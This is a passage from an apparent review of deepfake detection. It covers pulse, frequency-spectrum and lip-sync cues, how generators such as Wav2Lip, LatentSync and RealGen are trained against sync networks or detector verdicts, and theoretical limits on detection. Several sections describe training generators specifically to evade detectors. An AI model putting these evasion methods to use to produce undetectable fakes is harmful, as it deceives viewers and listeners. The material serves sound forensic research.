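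Seibold and colleagues also argue that the pulse cue can survive in the pattern of blood flow across the face, which follows facial anatomy. A swap that preserves the average colour change may still get that pattern wrong. They trained a network on maps of the local signals from some of their own videos and reached an AUC of 87.4%. They describe the result as preliminary and expect that attackers may try to imitate blood flow too. The test used evenly lit studio footage, which is close to ideal for measuring a pulse, so detection could be considerably worse on ordinary phone video.

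Research on the pulse cue continues with *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, from September 2026, which examines physiological disruption in fakes made from UBFC-rPPG and COHFACE, two public collections of face videos for pulse research. Seibold and colleagues tested only fakes made from real video, so their finding may not apply when a generator animates a single photo or works from a prompt. A still photo has no pulse to copy, but a generator trained on enough real video might learn to produce one. Even then, a convincing average pulse would not guarantee a convincing pattern of blood flow.

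### Traces of enlargement in the frequency spectrum

The third cue came from how generators build an image. Many start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps until it is full size, a process called upsampling. In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) showed that the two usual methods distort fine detail in opposite directions.

Suppose one row of a small image has brightness values 6, 6, 6, 6. The first method, transposed convolution, inserts zeros between them, giving 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0. This turns plain grey into the finest stripes the larger grid can hold, which a learned filter then has to smooth out. The second method fills each gap with the average of its neighbours, so a row of 2, 8, 2, 8 becomes 2, 5, 8, 5, 2, 5, 8. This adds no stripes, but the row lacks the fine detail that a real photo of that size would have.

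The effect is easier to see in an image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. If $\hat a_k$ is the strength and position of wave $k$ in a row of $N$ values, then doubling the row with zeros gives

$$\hat a^{\,\text{up}}_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}a_j\,e^{-2\pi i\,\frac{2jk}{2N}}=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}a_j\,e^{-2\pi i\,\frac{jk}{N}}=\hat a_{\,k \bmod N},\qquad k=0,\dots,2N-1$$

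The original spectrum now appears twice, with the extra copy in the high frequencies. Durall and colleagues found that a single learned filter of the usual size, 3 × 3 pixels, could not remove the distortion even when training penalised it heavily, but three layers of 5 × 5 filters could remove most of it.

Their simple detector converts an image to greyscale, computes the strength of every frequency, and adds up the values around rings of equal frequency. This produces one curve running from coarse to fine detail. A standard classifier then learns to tell the curves of real images from those of fakes. It reached 100% accuracy both on a collection of high-resolution faces and on smaller faces generated by four networks. On video from FaceForensics++, where the faces were only about 80 pixels across, accuracy was 85% on single frames and 90% when the results for a video's frames were combined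 by vote.

The perfect score on high-resolution faces may partly reflect differences between the data sources, because the real faces came from two photo datasets and the fake ones from two other sources. The theory explains why a trace should exist, but it also implies that the trace depends on the generator's design. Upsampling by inserting zeros tends to leave too much fine detail, while averaging leaves too little. A classifier that had learned to look for excess detail could therefore miss fakes that have too little.

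Durall and colleagues published a way to remove the cue in the same paper. They added a term to the generator's loss:

$$L_{\text{final}}=L_{\text{generator}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{spectral}}$$

The spectral term compares the curve of a generated image with the average curve of 1,000 real ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Together with the larger filters, it brought the generators' curves close to the real ones. It also made training more stable, which gives developers a reason to use it even if they don't care about detectors. Generators were being trained on the detector's measurement before most people could have used the detector. The experiment shows that developers can deliberately remove this cue in the laboratory by correcting the spectrum, but it doesn't show that the makers of fakes in circulation have done so.

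It also weakens the paper's broader claim that generative networks fail to reproduce the spectra of real images. The fault came from small filters and a loss that ignored the spectrum, and both can be changed. The fault can also disappear incidentally if a new design uses a better method of enlargement. Current video generators that work on compressed clips still have to turn them back into full-size pictures, so the step that caused the trace remains. Whether it leaves a usable trace depends on how each model does it, which can't be determined from the 2020 experiments because they used an older family of image generators. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, is pessimistic about such methods in general: "Simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate." Recompression and other changes to a finished fake can also weaken cues of this kind, whichever generator made it.

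As with the pulse, a finer version of the frequency cue could outlast the simple one. The spectral term matches only a curve averaged over every direction in the image, so it does not penalise a generator for putting too much detail along horizontal lines and too little along diagonal ones, as long as the average is right. A detector that measured each direction separately could still catch that error, until a developer added the same measurement to the loss.

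## How lip-sync accuracy became a training goal for generators

Durall and colleagues added the frequency cue to a generator's loss as an experiment. Developers have routinely done the same with lip timing since 2020, because generators trained without a separate score for it often produce lip movements that are out of sync with the audio.

Earlier systems trained the scoring network and the generator together. In *Realistic Speech-Driven Facial Animation with GANs*, Vougioukas, Petridis and Pantic (2019) animated a still photo from a speech recording. They used three discriminators, including one only for synchronisation, which compared 0.2-second clips of the lower face with the sound. It learned from real video with matching sound, real video with shifted sound, and generated video. LipGAN, from the group that later built Wav2Lip, also trained a sync discriminator alongside its generator.

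### Wav2Lip and the frozen sync network

Prajwal and colleagues found that LipGAN's discriminator was only about 56% accurate at distinguishing matching from mismatched sound in real clips, little better than guessing. For Wav2Lip, they trained a modified SyncNet on about 29 hours of real talking faces from LRS2, and it reached about 91% accuracy on the same test.

This network turns five frames of the lower face into a vector $v$ and the matching stretch of sound into a vector $s$. Its output is their cosine similarity:

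$$P_{\text{sync}}=\frac{v\cdot s}{\max(\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert,\ \epsilon)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last step of each encoder removes negative values, so the output lies between 0 and 1, and Prajwal and colleagues treat it as the probability that the lips and the sound are in sync. The sync loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over $N$ samples with probabilities $P_1$ to $P_N$:

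$$L_{\text{sync}}=-\,\frac{\ln P_1+\ln P_2+\dots+\ln P_N}{N}$$

The sync term in Wav2Lip's total loss rises steeply when the mouth clearly doesn't fit the words. A sync probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The term's weight is only 0.03, but the weight alone doesn't show how much the term matters, because the terms in the total loss are on different scales.

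Wav2Lip generates each frame separately, but the sync network takes five frames at once. During training, the generator therefore produces five consecutive frames, which the sync network scores together. The sync network's weights stay frozen.

The jump from 56% to 91% came from two changes, giving the sync network more frames and freezing its weights. Prajwal and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by training six versions of the network. In the table, accuracy is how often the sync network classified a pair correctly, and confidence is the score a separate SyncNet gave the finished generator's clips.

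| Frames per sample | Sync network kept training on generated faces | Sync network frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% accuracy, 3.19 confidence | 79.3% accuracy, 4.85 confidence |
| 3 | 72.3% accuracy, 3.21 confidence | 87.4% accuracy, 6.53 confidence |
| 5 | 73.6% accuracy, 3.51 confidence | 91.6% accuracy, 7.79 confidence |

With five frames, freezing the network alone raised accuracy by 18 points and more than doubled the generator's confidence score. Prajwal and colleagues think this is because generated faces contain visible flaws, so a network that keeps training on them learns to detect flaws instead of timing errors. Real video with the wrong sound has no such flaws, and the network classifies it as in sync. Deepfake detectors learn similar shortcuts from their datasets.

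However, if the generator produces mouth shapes that score well but look unnatural, a frozen network can't learn to reject them.

### Fakes that score above real video

The separate SyncNet was the public version, which Chung and Zisserman had trained on different video. Prajwal and colleagues paired each test face with speech from another clip, had the generators redraw the mouth, and compared SyncNet's average confidence on the results with its average on real video.

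| Test set | LipGAN | Wav2Lip | Wav2Lip with visual discriminator | Real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRW | 3.35 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 6.93 |
| LRS2 | 3.20 | 7.79 | 7.78 | 7.84 |
| LRS3 | 3.19 | 7.89 | 7.57 | 7.59 |

When trained without its visual discriminator, Wav2Lip had a higher SyncNet confidence score than real video on LRW and LRS3 and a slightly lower one on LRS2, the only one of the three datasets it was trained on. It also scored better than real video on all three in SyncNet's average distance, where lower is better.

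In a genuine recording, the mouth on screen made the sound, so a fake can't be better synchronised in the everyday sense. It can still get a higher SyncNet confidence score, which measures only how clearly the best offset between audio and video stands out from the others. Real speakers mumble, turn their heads and barely move their lips on some words, all of which can make the match less clear. Wav2Lip was trained against a network that penalises unclear matches, so it probably generates clearer mouth shapes than many people make.

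On LRW, a detector that flags low sync confidence would rate the average real clip as more suspicious than the average fake, and moving the threshold wouldn't fix that. The five-frame version of SpeechForensics had the same problem when it ranked almost every Wav2Lip fake above almost every real recording.

Wav2Lip's training did not use the public SyncNet, so it counts as a held-out network. But it closely resembles the network used in training. Both use five frames and learned the same task, so a mouth that scores well on one is likely to score well on the other.

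### LatentSync and the return of the problem in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate by removing noise, also needed to be trained for lip-sync accuracy. At ByteDance, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one to redraw the mouth from speech in *LatentSync*, but its lip movements depended little on the sound. The model could predict the lips from the visible cheeks, eyes and facial muscles. This works in training, where the face and the speech come from the same clip, but fails when a user supplies new speech, because the rest of the face still matches the old words.

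Li and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how much of the face they hid. Without a sync loss, confidence rose from 2.5 with the smallest mask to 6.7 with the largest, as the model had less of the face to work from. With a sync loss, it stayed between 8.3 and 9.1 regardless of mask size.

Adding that loss took some work, because SyncNet scores clean pictures and a diffusion model trains on noisy, compressed ones. Li and colleagues estimate the clean version in a single step:

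$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy compressed video, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the model's prediction of its noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ describes how much of the original signal is left at step $t$. They then decode the estimate into 16 ordinary frames and pass the frames and the sound to the sync network. They also tried a sync network that works directly on the compressed video.

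On HDTF, a collection of high-definition talking-face videos, confidence was 4.6 with no sync loss, 7.9 with the compressed version and 8.9 with decoded frames. Li and colleagues suspect that compression discards some detail around the lips.

They also built a better sync network, which reached 94% accuracy on HDTF, compared with 91% for the best earlier one. Such networks are hard to train because the loss often gets stuck at 0.69, the value a network gets by answering 50% every time. Using larger batches of examples and 16 frames instead of five helped.

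LatentSync's 16-frame window lasts 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second, about three times as long as Wav2Lip's. SpeechForensics detected Wav2Lip's videos by comparing lips and sound over longer stretches than Wav2Lip had trained on, and LatentSync closes part of that gap. A 25-frame version got stuck early in training and ended up no better than the 16-frame one.

Li and colleagues also used the public version of SyncNet to prepare LatentSync's training data, correcting delays between sound and picture and removing clips with a confidence below 3. In *LiveSync*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at JD Technology also use SyncNet to filter training data. Their generator makes some of its own training examples, and they discard those with low sync scores. They also train the generator with a frozen SyncNet, using a loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity, so the 2020 approach was still in use in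 October 2026.

LiveSync reached a confidence score of 9.14 on HDTF, against 8.42 for Wav2Lip in the same test. Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same dataset. LatentSync scored 8.9 on HDTF in its developers' tests, 8.10 in *Lip Forcing* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) and 6.81 in LiveSync's comparison, and each group chose its own clips and procedures. A claim that a fake outscores real video therefore needs both scores from one test. In *Lip Forcing*'s HDTF test, real video scored 7.95, below LatentSync at 8.10 and Wav2Lip at 8.56. Luo and colleagues list no score for real video.

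### Lip-reading networks as a loss

SpeechForensics uses AV-HuBERT to analyse longer stretches of speech, and some generators have been trained using the same network. *Seeing What You Said* (2023) introduced TalkLip, the generator that LipFD had trouble detecting. Its developers added a component to AV-HuBERT that turns lip movements into words, trained the combined network on transcripts, and froze it. While the generator trains, this lip-reader transcribes the generated mouth movements, and the loss penalises the generator when the words are wrong. A second loss term trains TalkLip to match lip features to audio features.

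*Audio-Visual Speech Representation Expert for Enhanced Talking Face Video Generation and Evaluation* tests AV-HuBERT features in three losses. The first compares the generated lips with the sound, the second compares them with the real lips from the original video, and the third compares combined features of face and sound in the generated and real clips. The first loss is close to the quantity that SpeechForensics calculates to decide whether a clip is fake.

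So at least two published generators use AV-HuBERT, the network behind SpeechForensics and AVH-Align, in training. They don't necessarily defeat these detectors. A lip-reader can recover the right words from a mouth that moves oddly between them, and SpeechForensics compares features frame by frame, so it could still find a mismatch. But a good SpeechForensics result on Wav2Lip is weak evidence of how well it would detect fakes from generators like these.

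### Rewards and preference pairs for joint audio-video models

A sync score can also serve as a reward. Cho and colleagues used SyncNet's confidence as the reward for Lip Forcing, a lip-sync system fast enough for live video. Clips with higher confidence had more influence on each training update. Confidence rose only slightly, from 6.81 to 6.88, in the version they adopted.

*AV-GRPO* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) further trains LTX-2.3, an open joint audio-video model with 22 billion parameters and two linked halves, one for picture and one for sound. The synchronisation reward comes from Synchformer, a network that estimates the offset between sound and picture. The resulting measure, DeSync, is lower for better-matched clips, so the reward is DeSync with its sign reversed.

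Comparing clips fairly is difficult when both halves vary, because sound is easier to match to a steady scene than to a busy one. Xu and colleagues therefore keep one half fixed at a time. The model generates one soundtrack and then a group of videos to go with it. Each video gets a total reward $R_i$, which training compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

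As an invented example, if four videos for the same soundtrack had DeSync values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, their relative scores on synchronisation alone would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training would then make the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The actual reward also includes picture quality and how well the video fits the prompt. Every four training steps the halves swap roles, and the model generates several soundtracks for one video.

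All of this ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so a fairly small laboratory could repeat it.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SyncDPO*, use no sync network in training. They start from Ovi, another open joint model, and train it on pairs of clips. The preferred clip is a real, synchronised recording. The other is a copy in which they have spoiled the match, for example by changing the speed of the picture or the sound, shifting one of them by up to 2.5 seconds, or swapping in sound or picture from another clip. In simplified notation, the loss is

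$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{spoiled}}-\Delta_{\text{real}})\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's prediction error on a clip minus the error of a frozen copy of the original model. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the real clip than the spoiled one, compared with where it started. Chung and Zisserman trained SyncNet on much the same contrast, between real pairs and pairs with shifted sound. Cheng and colleagues apply it straight to the generator.

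For speech, however, shifting the sound on its own lowered lip-sync confidence from 7.08 to 6.57, perhaps because generated mouth movements are rarely off by one constant delay. Swaps and speed changes worked best, so the final method starts with about equal numbers of each and gradually uses more speed changes, which are harder to tell from the real clip.

The table gives the results before and after training. Lower is better for DeSync and SyncNet distance, and higher is better for the other two measures.

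| Method | Measure and test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-GRPO | DeSync, JavisBench | 0.757 | 0.607 |
| AV-GRPO | DeSync, VABench | 0.800 | 0.542 |
| AV-GRPO | Lip Sync score, VABench | 1.351 | 1.646 |
| SyncDPO | SyncNet confidence, LRS2 | 7.08 | 7.18 |
| SyncDPO | SyncNet distance, LRS2 | 8.15 | 7.83 |
| SyncDPO | DeSync, AVSync15 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| SyncDPO | DeSync, VABench | 0.70 | 0.43 |

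The AV-GRPO figures are for the version that retrained all of the model's weights. A version that trained far fewer weights reached an even lower DeSync of 0.554 on JavisBench. DeSync was expected to fall because it was part of the reward. The rise in the Lip Sync score, which was not part of the reward, is better evidence that the timing of speech improved.

SyncDPO's training used none of these measures, but it improved lip sync only slightly. It helped much more with other sounds, such as impacts and gunshots. Cheng and colleagues trained it once on clips similar to the tests and once on a broader collection. The AVSync15 result comes from the first run, and the other DeSync result and the SyncNet distance come from the second. Lip-sync confidence was 7.18 in both. Ordinary further training on the same real clips lowered that confidence to 6.75 and 6.90, so even the slight gain seems to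 have required examples of bad timing.

Both sets of main results show that developers can improve the timing of joint models after the main training. Neither set includes real video, so the results don't show how close those models have come to real speech.

All of these researchers were trying to improve quality, and weaker detection is a by-product. Li and colleagues mention dubbing, avatars and video calls as applications, and Cheng and colleagues wanted to stop mismatched sound from reducing realism. Prajwal and colleagues asked users to label their results as synthetic and hoped that releasing the code would encourage research on detection. Vougioukas and colleagues did consider detectors when they trained their system to blink. They noted that missing expressions unsettle viewers and that an existing detector used missing blinks to expose fakes.

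### Whether a high score means natural speech

There is good evidence, some of it from Wav2Lip's own evaluation, that a generator can earn a high sync score without moving the mouth naturally, in which case these scores overstate how good the fakes are. Prajwal and colleagues had 14 people rate videos from the web for sync accuracy on a five-point scale. Wav2Lip's videos averaged between 3.98 and 4.24, depending on the type of video, and real videos with their original speech averaged 4.83. SyncNet gave the fakes higher confidence scores than the real videos, 7.27 to 8.22 compared with 7.05.

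Cho and colleagues found an even greater mismatch between SyncNet's scores and viewers' ratings. The table compares SyncNet's confidence on HDTF with viewers' average ratings (from 1 to 5) for seven lip-sync systems.

| System | SyncNet confidence | Viewers' rating of sync | Viewers' rating of picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 8.56 | 3.43 | 2.60 |
| Diff2Lip | 8.35 | 3.15 | 2.25 |
| VideoReTalking | 8.22 | 3.49 | 3.00 |
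| LatentSync | 8.10 | 3.96 | 3.54 |
| MuseTalk | 7.94 | 3.47 | 3.34 |
| Lip Forcing (14B) | 7.59 | 4.38 | 4.33 |
| X-Dub | 7.58 | 4.40 | 4.13 |

Viewers gave the best sync ratings to the two systems with the lowest SyncNet confidence scores, both below real video's 7.95. Cho and colleagues suggest that Wav2Lip and VideoReTalking over-fitted to SyncNet, meaning that training raised their SyncNet scores at the expense of realism.

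The ratings don't measure timing alone, though. Picture quality follows nearly the same order, and people may mark down the sync of a blurry mouth because it is blurry. Cho and colleagues partly attribute their system's good sync rating to its overall quality. The viewers saw clips from a second dataset as well as HDTF, and they weren't asked to rate real video. The results show that SyncNet's ranking predicts viewers' preferences poorly, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from lip movement.

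In *SyncReward*, a larger study covering joint models, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) collected professional ratings of synchronisation for 80,000 clips from eight generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 2.0. On a separate set of 1,000 clips, they measured how closely automatic scores matched people's rankings, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For speech, Synchformer scored only 32.9 and the best existing specialised measure scored 47.2. They did not test SyncNet.

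Guan and colleagues then trained LTX-2.3 on several of these scores as rewards. One, AV-Align, measures whether sounds begin when visible movement peaks. Training on it raised AV-Align from 0.306 to 0.420 but worsened results on the other three automatic measures. Training on Synchformer lowered DeSync from 0.327 to 0.185. People also preferred the Synchformer-trained model to the original, with a preference score of 45 compared with 32, but a model trained on human ratings scored 66. Guan and colleagues describe these preference scores as provisional.

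The objection is therefore right about quality, but it does little to help a detector that relies on the same kind of score. A detector that flags low SyncNet confidence still misses a fake whose unnaturally clear mouth shapes give it a high score. To catch that fake, a detector would have to measure the unnatural clarity directly or treat unusually high scores as suspicious. The second approach might catch Wav2Lip, but probably not X-Dub or Lip Forcing, which scored slightly below real video in Cho and colleagues' test.

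Developers are also moving away from the scores that allow this. Guan and colleagues' reward, which was trained on human ratings, agreed with people much better on speech, at 79.7, and training on it lowered DeSync to 0.187, almost as far as training directly on Synchformer did. But the reward had faults. In one example, the singer's lips matched the voice better, but the instrument requested in the prompt disappeared. A generator trained on such a reward learns to fix the timing errors that people notice, so detectors have to rely on the ones people overlook.

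## Training a generator on a detector's verdict

A sync score improves one thing. A developer who wants more realism in general can use a deepfake detector's verdict as the reward instead.

The best-documented example is *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an image generator designed to fix the "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens" that leading models still produced in images of people. Other developers had tried rewards based on human preference, but Ye and colleagues argue that preference is the wrong measure, because a candid snapshot can look completely real and still get a low score for being unattractive. A detector should lower an image's score only for signs of AI generation. Ye and colleagues therefore trained the generator to fool detectors as a way to make its images more realistic.

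### How RealGen's reward works

In RealGen, a language model expands the user's short prompt into a detailed description. An image generator built on FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, then turns the description into a picture. The reward combines three scores for that picture.

Two of the scores come from detectors. Forensic-Chat, built on a model that takes both images and text, looks for visible flaws such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. Its score is the probability it gives to the answer "real". OmniAID looks for less visible traces, such as abnormal noise patterns, and its score is 1 minus the probability that the picture is fake. The remaining score measures how well the picture matches the prompt. Without it, the generator could raise its reward by drawing something easier to make realistic than what the prompt describes.

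As in AV-GRPO, training compares a group of attempts at the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Ye and colleagues trained the language model first, then the image generator, and kept both detectors frozen throughout.

Some researchers build both detectors and generators. Junyan Ye and Zhiyuan Yan, who both helped develop RealGen, also worked on Forensic-Chat. Ye worked on OmniAID as well, and Yan worked on Effort, a detector that the RealGen group kept out of the reward to use for testing.

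### Scores inside and outside the reward

Each generator drew pictures from the captions of 1,000 real photographs. Ye and colleagues scored the pictures with the two detectors in the reward and two held-out judges, Effort and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5, which they prompted to check for typical AI flaws. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the picture is more likely to be real. In a separate test, GPT-5 compared a generated picture with a real photograph for the same caption and had to choose the more realistic one. The last column gives the share of comparisons the generated pictures won.

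| Generator | Forensic-Chat (in reward) | OmniAID (in reward) | Effort (held out) | GPT-5 (held out) | Wins against real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, the base model | 41 | 21 | 15 | 43 | 13% |
| RealGen | 71 | 38 | 32 | 93 | 43% |
| RealGen with prompt rewriting | 81 | 47 | 38 | 97 | 50% |
| SRPO | 64 | 40 | 25 | 81 | 41% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 76 | 34 | 6 | 71 | 34% |

The gains carried over to the held-out judges. Before prompt rewriting, Effort's score rose by about 17 points, as much as OmniAID's, although only OmniAID was in the reward. If the generator had merely learned the quirks of two detectors, Effort's score should have risen much less. Ye and colleagues conclude that RealGen learned realism that generalises.

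When Ye and colleagues trained on two human-preference scores instead of a detector's verdict, Effort's score fell slightly from the base model's 15, to 13 and 11, and GPT-5's stayed close to its starting point, at 45 and 39. So reinforcement learning by itself doesn't produce the effect. However, they also trained RealGen on real photographs before the reinforcement learning began, which may account for some of the gain.

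Of the two held-out judges, Effort provides better evidence than GPT-5. GPT-5 looks for visible flaws, as Forensic-Chat does, so the rise in its score from 43 to 93 resembles the high scores that Wav2Lip got from the public SyncNet, a separate network with much the same task. The rise shows that RealGen's pictures have fewer obvious faults, but gives little information about hidden traces. Effort is a specialised detector and a harder test. RealGen with prompt rewriting got the highest Effort score of any generator in the comparison, but that was only 38.

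SRPO, a generator trained on human preferences in a way that improves realism, scored 40 on OmniAID, slightly above RealGen without prompt rewriting. Developers can evidently raise a detector's score a good deal without using any detector in training. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 has few of the flaws that Forensic-Chat checks for, but its Effort score of 6 was the lowest of all. Removing visible flaws can therefore leave hidden traces in place, and a detector that relies on them may keep working after people can no longer see anything wrong.

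Prompt rewriting raised each judge's score by 4 to 10 points without any change to the image generator. The language model had learned to write prompts for richer scenes with natural imperfections, so detector scores depend partly on what a picture shows. All three human-preference scores in the same test fell with rewriting, which fits the argument that realism differs from attractiveness.

In the direct comparisons, GPT-5 picked the real photograph 87% of the time against the base model, 57% against RealGen and 50% against RealGen with rewriting. These figures can be read much like an AUC, where 50% is chance, so GPT-5 did no better than guessing against RealGen with rewriting. These results are for GPT-5, a model from 2025, and another judge might still tell the pictures apart.

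### How real photographs score

The results table in *RealGen* has no row for real photographs, so Effort's score of 38 for RealGen's pictures is hard to interpret. Effort could probably still separate most of these pictures from photographs if photographs averaged 90, but it would be nearly useless against RealGen if they averaged 40. Effort gives every generator a low score, which could mean either that it detects generated pictures well or that it gives low scores to all pictures, including real photographs.

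Another benchmark shows that this is a real problem. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Effort on a large set of images, half real and half from 26 recent generators. The released version labelled 86% of the real images as real, but also 91% of the generated ones, so its overall accuracy was slightly worse than guessing.

This is almost the opposite of the pattern in the RealGen test, where no generator averaged more than 38. The two groups tested different images and may have used different released versions of Effort. Ding and colleagues also re-saved every image as a JPEG, which can remove fine traces. After they retrained Effort on a small part of their benchmark, it correctly labelled 75% of generated images but still flagged 35% of real ones as fake.

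*OmniAID* (2025) reports that the standard version of its detector correctly labelled 78.7% of real and 75.6% of fake images on Chameleon, a collection of convincing images from the web. A version trained on different data reached 91.4% overall. These figures are shares of correct labels, not average probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with RealGen's 47. But they suggest that real photographs would average well above 47, in which case OmniAID could still detect many of RealGen's pictures even though it was part of the reward.

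The scores also depend on the prompts. On a different set of photographic prompts, OmniAID's average score for FLUX-Pro, another generator in the comparison, was 40 instead of 22. Such scores are useful for ranking generators within one test, but they measure how detectable a generator is only when the same test includes real photographs.

### Released models, speech and video

Commercial developers have used similar rewards. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2025) describes using detectors at two stages of building an open image generator. The team found that even a small share of AI-made pictures in the training data gave the output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, so it built a detector to remove those pictures. Later, also to make textures realistic, it included an AI-image detector among the rewards for reinforcement learning, alongside scores for distortion, human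 preference and legible text.

It is less clear whether Alibaba's Z-Image was trained on a detector's verdict. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a reward model that scores images on instruction following, aesthetic quality and "AI-Content Detection perception". That last phrase could refer to a forensic detector's verdict or to how artificial an image looks to people. A fast version, Z-Image-Turbo, ranked first among open models on a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of images, so rewards of this general kind are already used to train popular generators.

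It is unknown whether the reward made Z-Image harder to detect. The detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) had an average AUC of 93.4% across 14 recent generators, including Z-Image-Turbo. But the average would be the same if the detector had scored 50% on Z-Image-Turbo, no better than guessing, and averaged 96.7% on the other 13.

A direct equivalent now exists for speech. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) trained a speech generator against frozen detectors, explicitly to evade detection. The AUC of AASIST, a held-out detector, fell from 99.95% to 87% when they trained against one other detector and to 85% when they trained against two. The AUCs of the two targeted detectors fell much further, to 58% and 60%.

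Twenty expert listeners also rated the new speech as more realistic. Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors partly respond to flaws that people can hear, so removing these flaws helps the speech both fool detectors and sound realistic. But the amount of transfer may not be typical. All three detectors were trained on the same real recordings and the same generator's original output, so they probably relied on similar cues. A detector trained on different data might have had a smaller drop in performance.

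As of December 2026, no published video generator appears to have used a deepfake detector's verdict as its reward. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of how developers refine these models after their main training, describes rewards such as how closely the camera's path matches a reference video's. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) mentions detection results only as a possible future signal for making video more realistic.

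The nearest published method, in *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026), uses software that detects people in a picture rather than fakes. The reward should fall when a generated person has an extra limb, an abnormal pose or an implausible movement. A deepfake detector might check some of the same things, but this reward doesn't cover hidden traces or the match between speech and face. There is no video equivalent yet, but one may appear, since the sync rewards for joint audio-video models already use the same kind of reinforcement learning.

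### The most that any detector could achieve

These experiments tested particular detectors, but every possible detector is limited by how much a generator's output overlaps with real media. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this limit. The paper is about text, but the formula holds for any two kinds of data.

It uses the total variation distance, or TV, between real and fake. Take any rule that flags some items as fake, and let $A$ be the set of items it would flag. TV is the largest difference that any such rule could achieve between its detection rate and its false-positive rate:

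$$\text{TV}=\max_A\big[P_{\text{fake}}(A)-P_{\text{real}}(A)\big]$$

A TV of 0 means that the generator produces every possible item exactly as often as it occurs in real media. A TV of 1 means that real and fake never overlap, so a perfect detector is possible. The bound on AUC, written as a number from 0 to 1, is

$$\text{AUC}\le\frac12+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

The reason is fairly simple. At a false-positive rate of $x$, the detection rate can't be higher than $x+\text{TV}$, by the definition of TV, and it can't be higher than 1. The AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, so it can't exceed the area under that ceiling:

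$$\int_0^{1-\text{TV}}(x+\text{TV})\,dx+\int_{1-\text{TV}}^{1}1\,dx=\frac{1-\text{TV}^2}{2}+\text{TV}$$

which is the same expression as the bound.

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUC is at most 0.595, not much better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5, it is at most 0.875. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector could catch at most 11% of fakes in the first case and 51% in the second. If 1% of items were fake, at most 10% of its alarms at that rate would be correct in the first case and 34% in the second.

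### Why matching one feature is not enough

A generator can match real media on every feature that developers measure separately and still differ greatly from it overall. Suppose the only two features of a clip are whether the lips are closed at a given moment and whether the sound at that moment needs closed lips. Each is true half the time in both real and fake clips, but the two always agree in real clips and are independent in fakes.

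| Lips | Sound | Share of real clips | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Needs closed lips | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Open | Allows open lips | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Closed | Allows open lips | 0 | 1/4 |
| Open | Needs closed lips | 0 | 1/4 |

A detector given only the lips cannot tell real clips from fakes, because the lips are closed in half of each. The same is true of a detector given only the sound. A detector that compares the two can flag every clip in which they disagree, which catches half the fakes and flags no real clips. The total variation distance (TV) between real and fake clips is therefore 0.5.

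The best AUC in this example is 0.75. Half the time, a random fake has a mismatch and scores above any real clip. The other half of the time, it looks exactly like a real clip and the comparison is a coin toss, so the total is

$$\frac12\times1+\frac12\times\frac12=0.75$$

This is below the bound of 0.875 for a TV of 0.5. To reach the bound, a detector would have to catch the remaining fakes while its false positive rate rose by only one percentage point for each extra point of detection. Here the rate rises by two points, because every remaining fake looks like a real clip and real clips of that kind are twice as common. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) states that the best detector always attains the bound, but this example shows that it need not.

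A developer could fix the mismatch by training the generator on the pair, as a sync loss does for lips and sound, but real and fake clips could still differ in how three features combine. Suppose each clip has three features that act like fair coin flips. In real clips the number of heads is always even, while in fakes the three flips are independent. Each feature then has the same distribution in real and fake clips, and so does each pair. Only a detector that examines all three together can find a difference, and its best AUC is again 0.75.

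This favours detectors in principle, because a detector needs to find only one combination of features that the generator got wrong. Finding it is difficult, though, because a hundred features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The bound ignores this difficulty by assuming a perfect detector that already checks the right combination.

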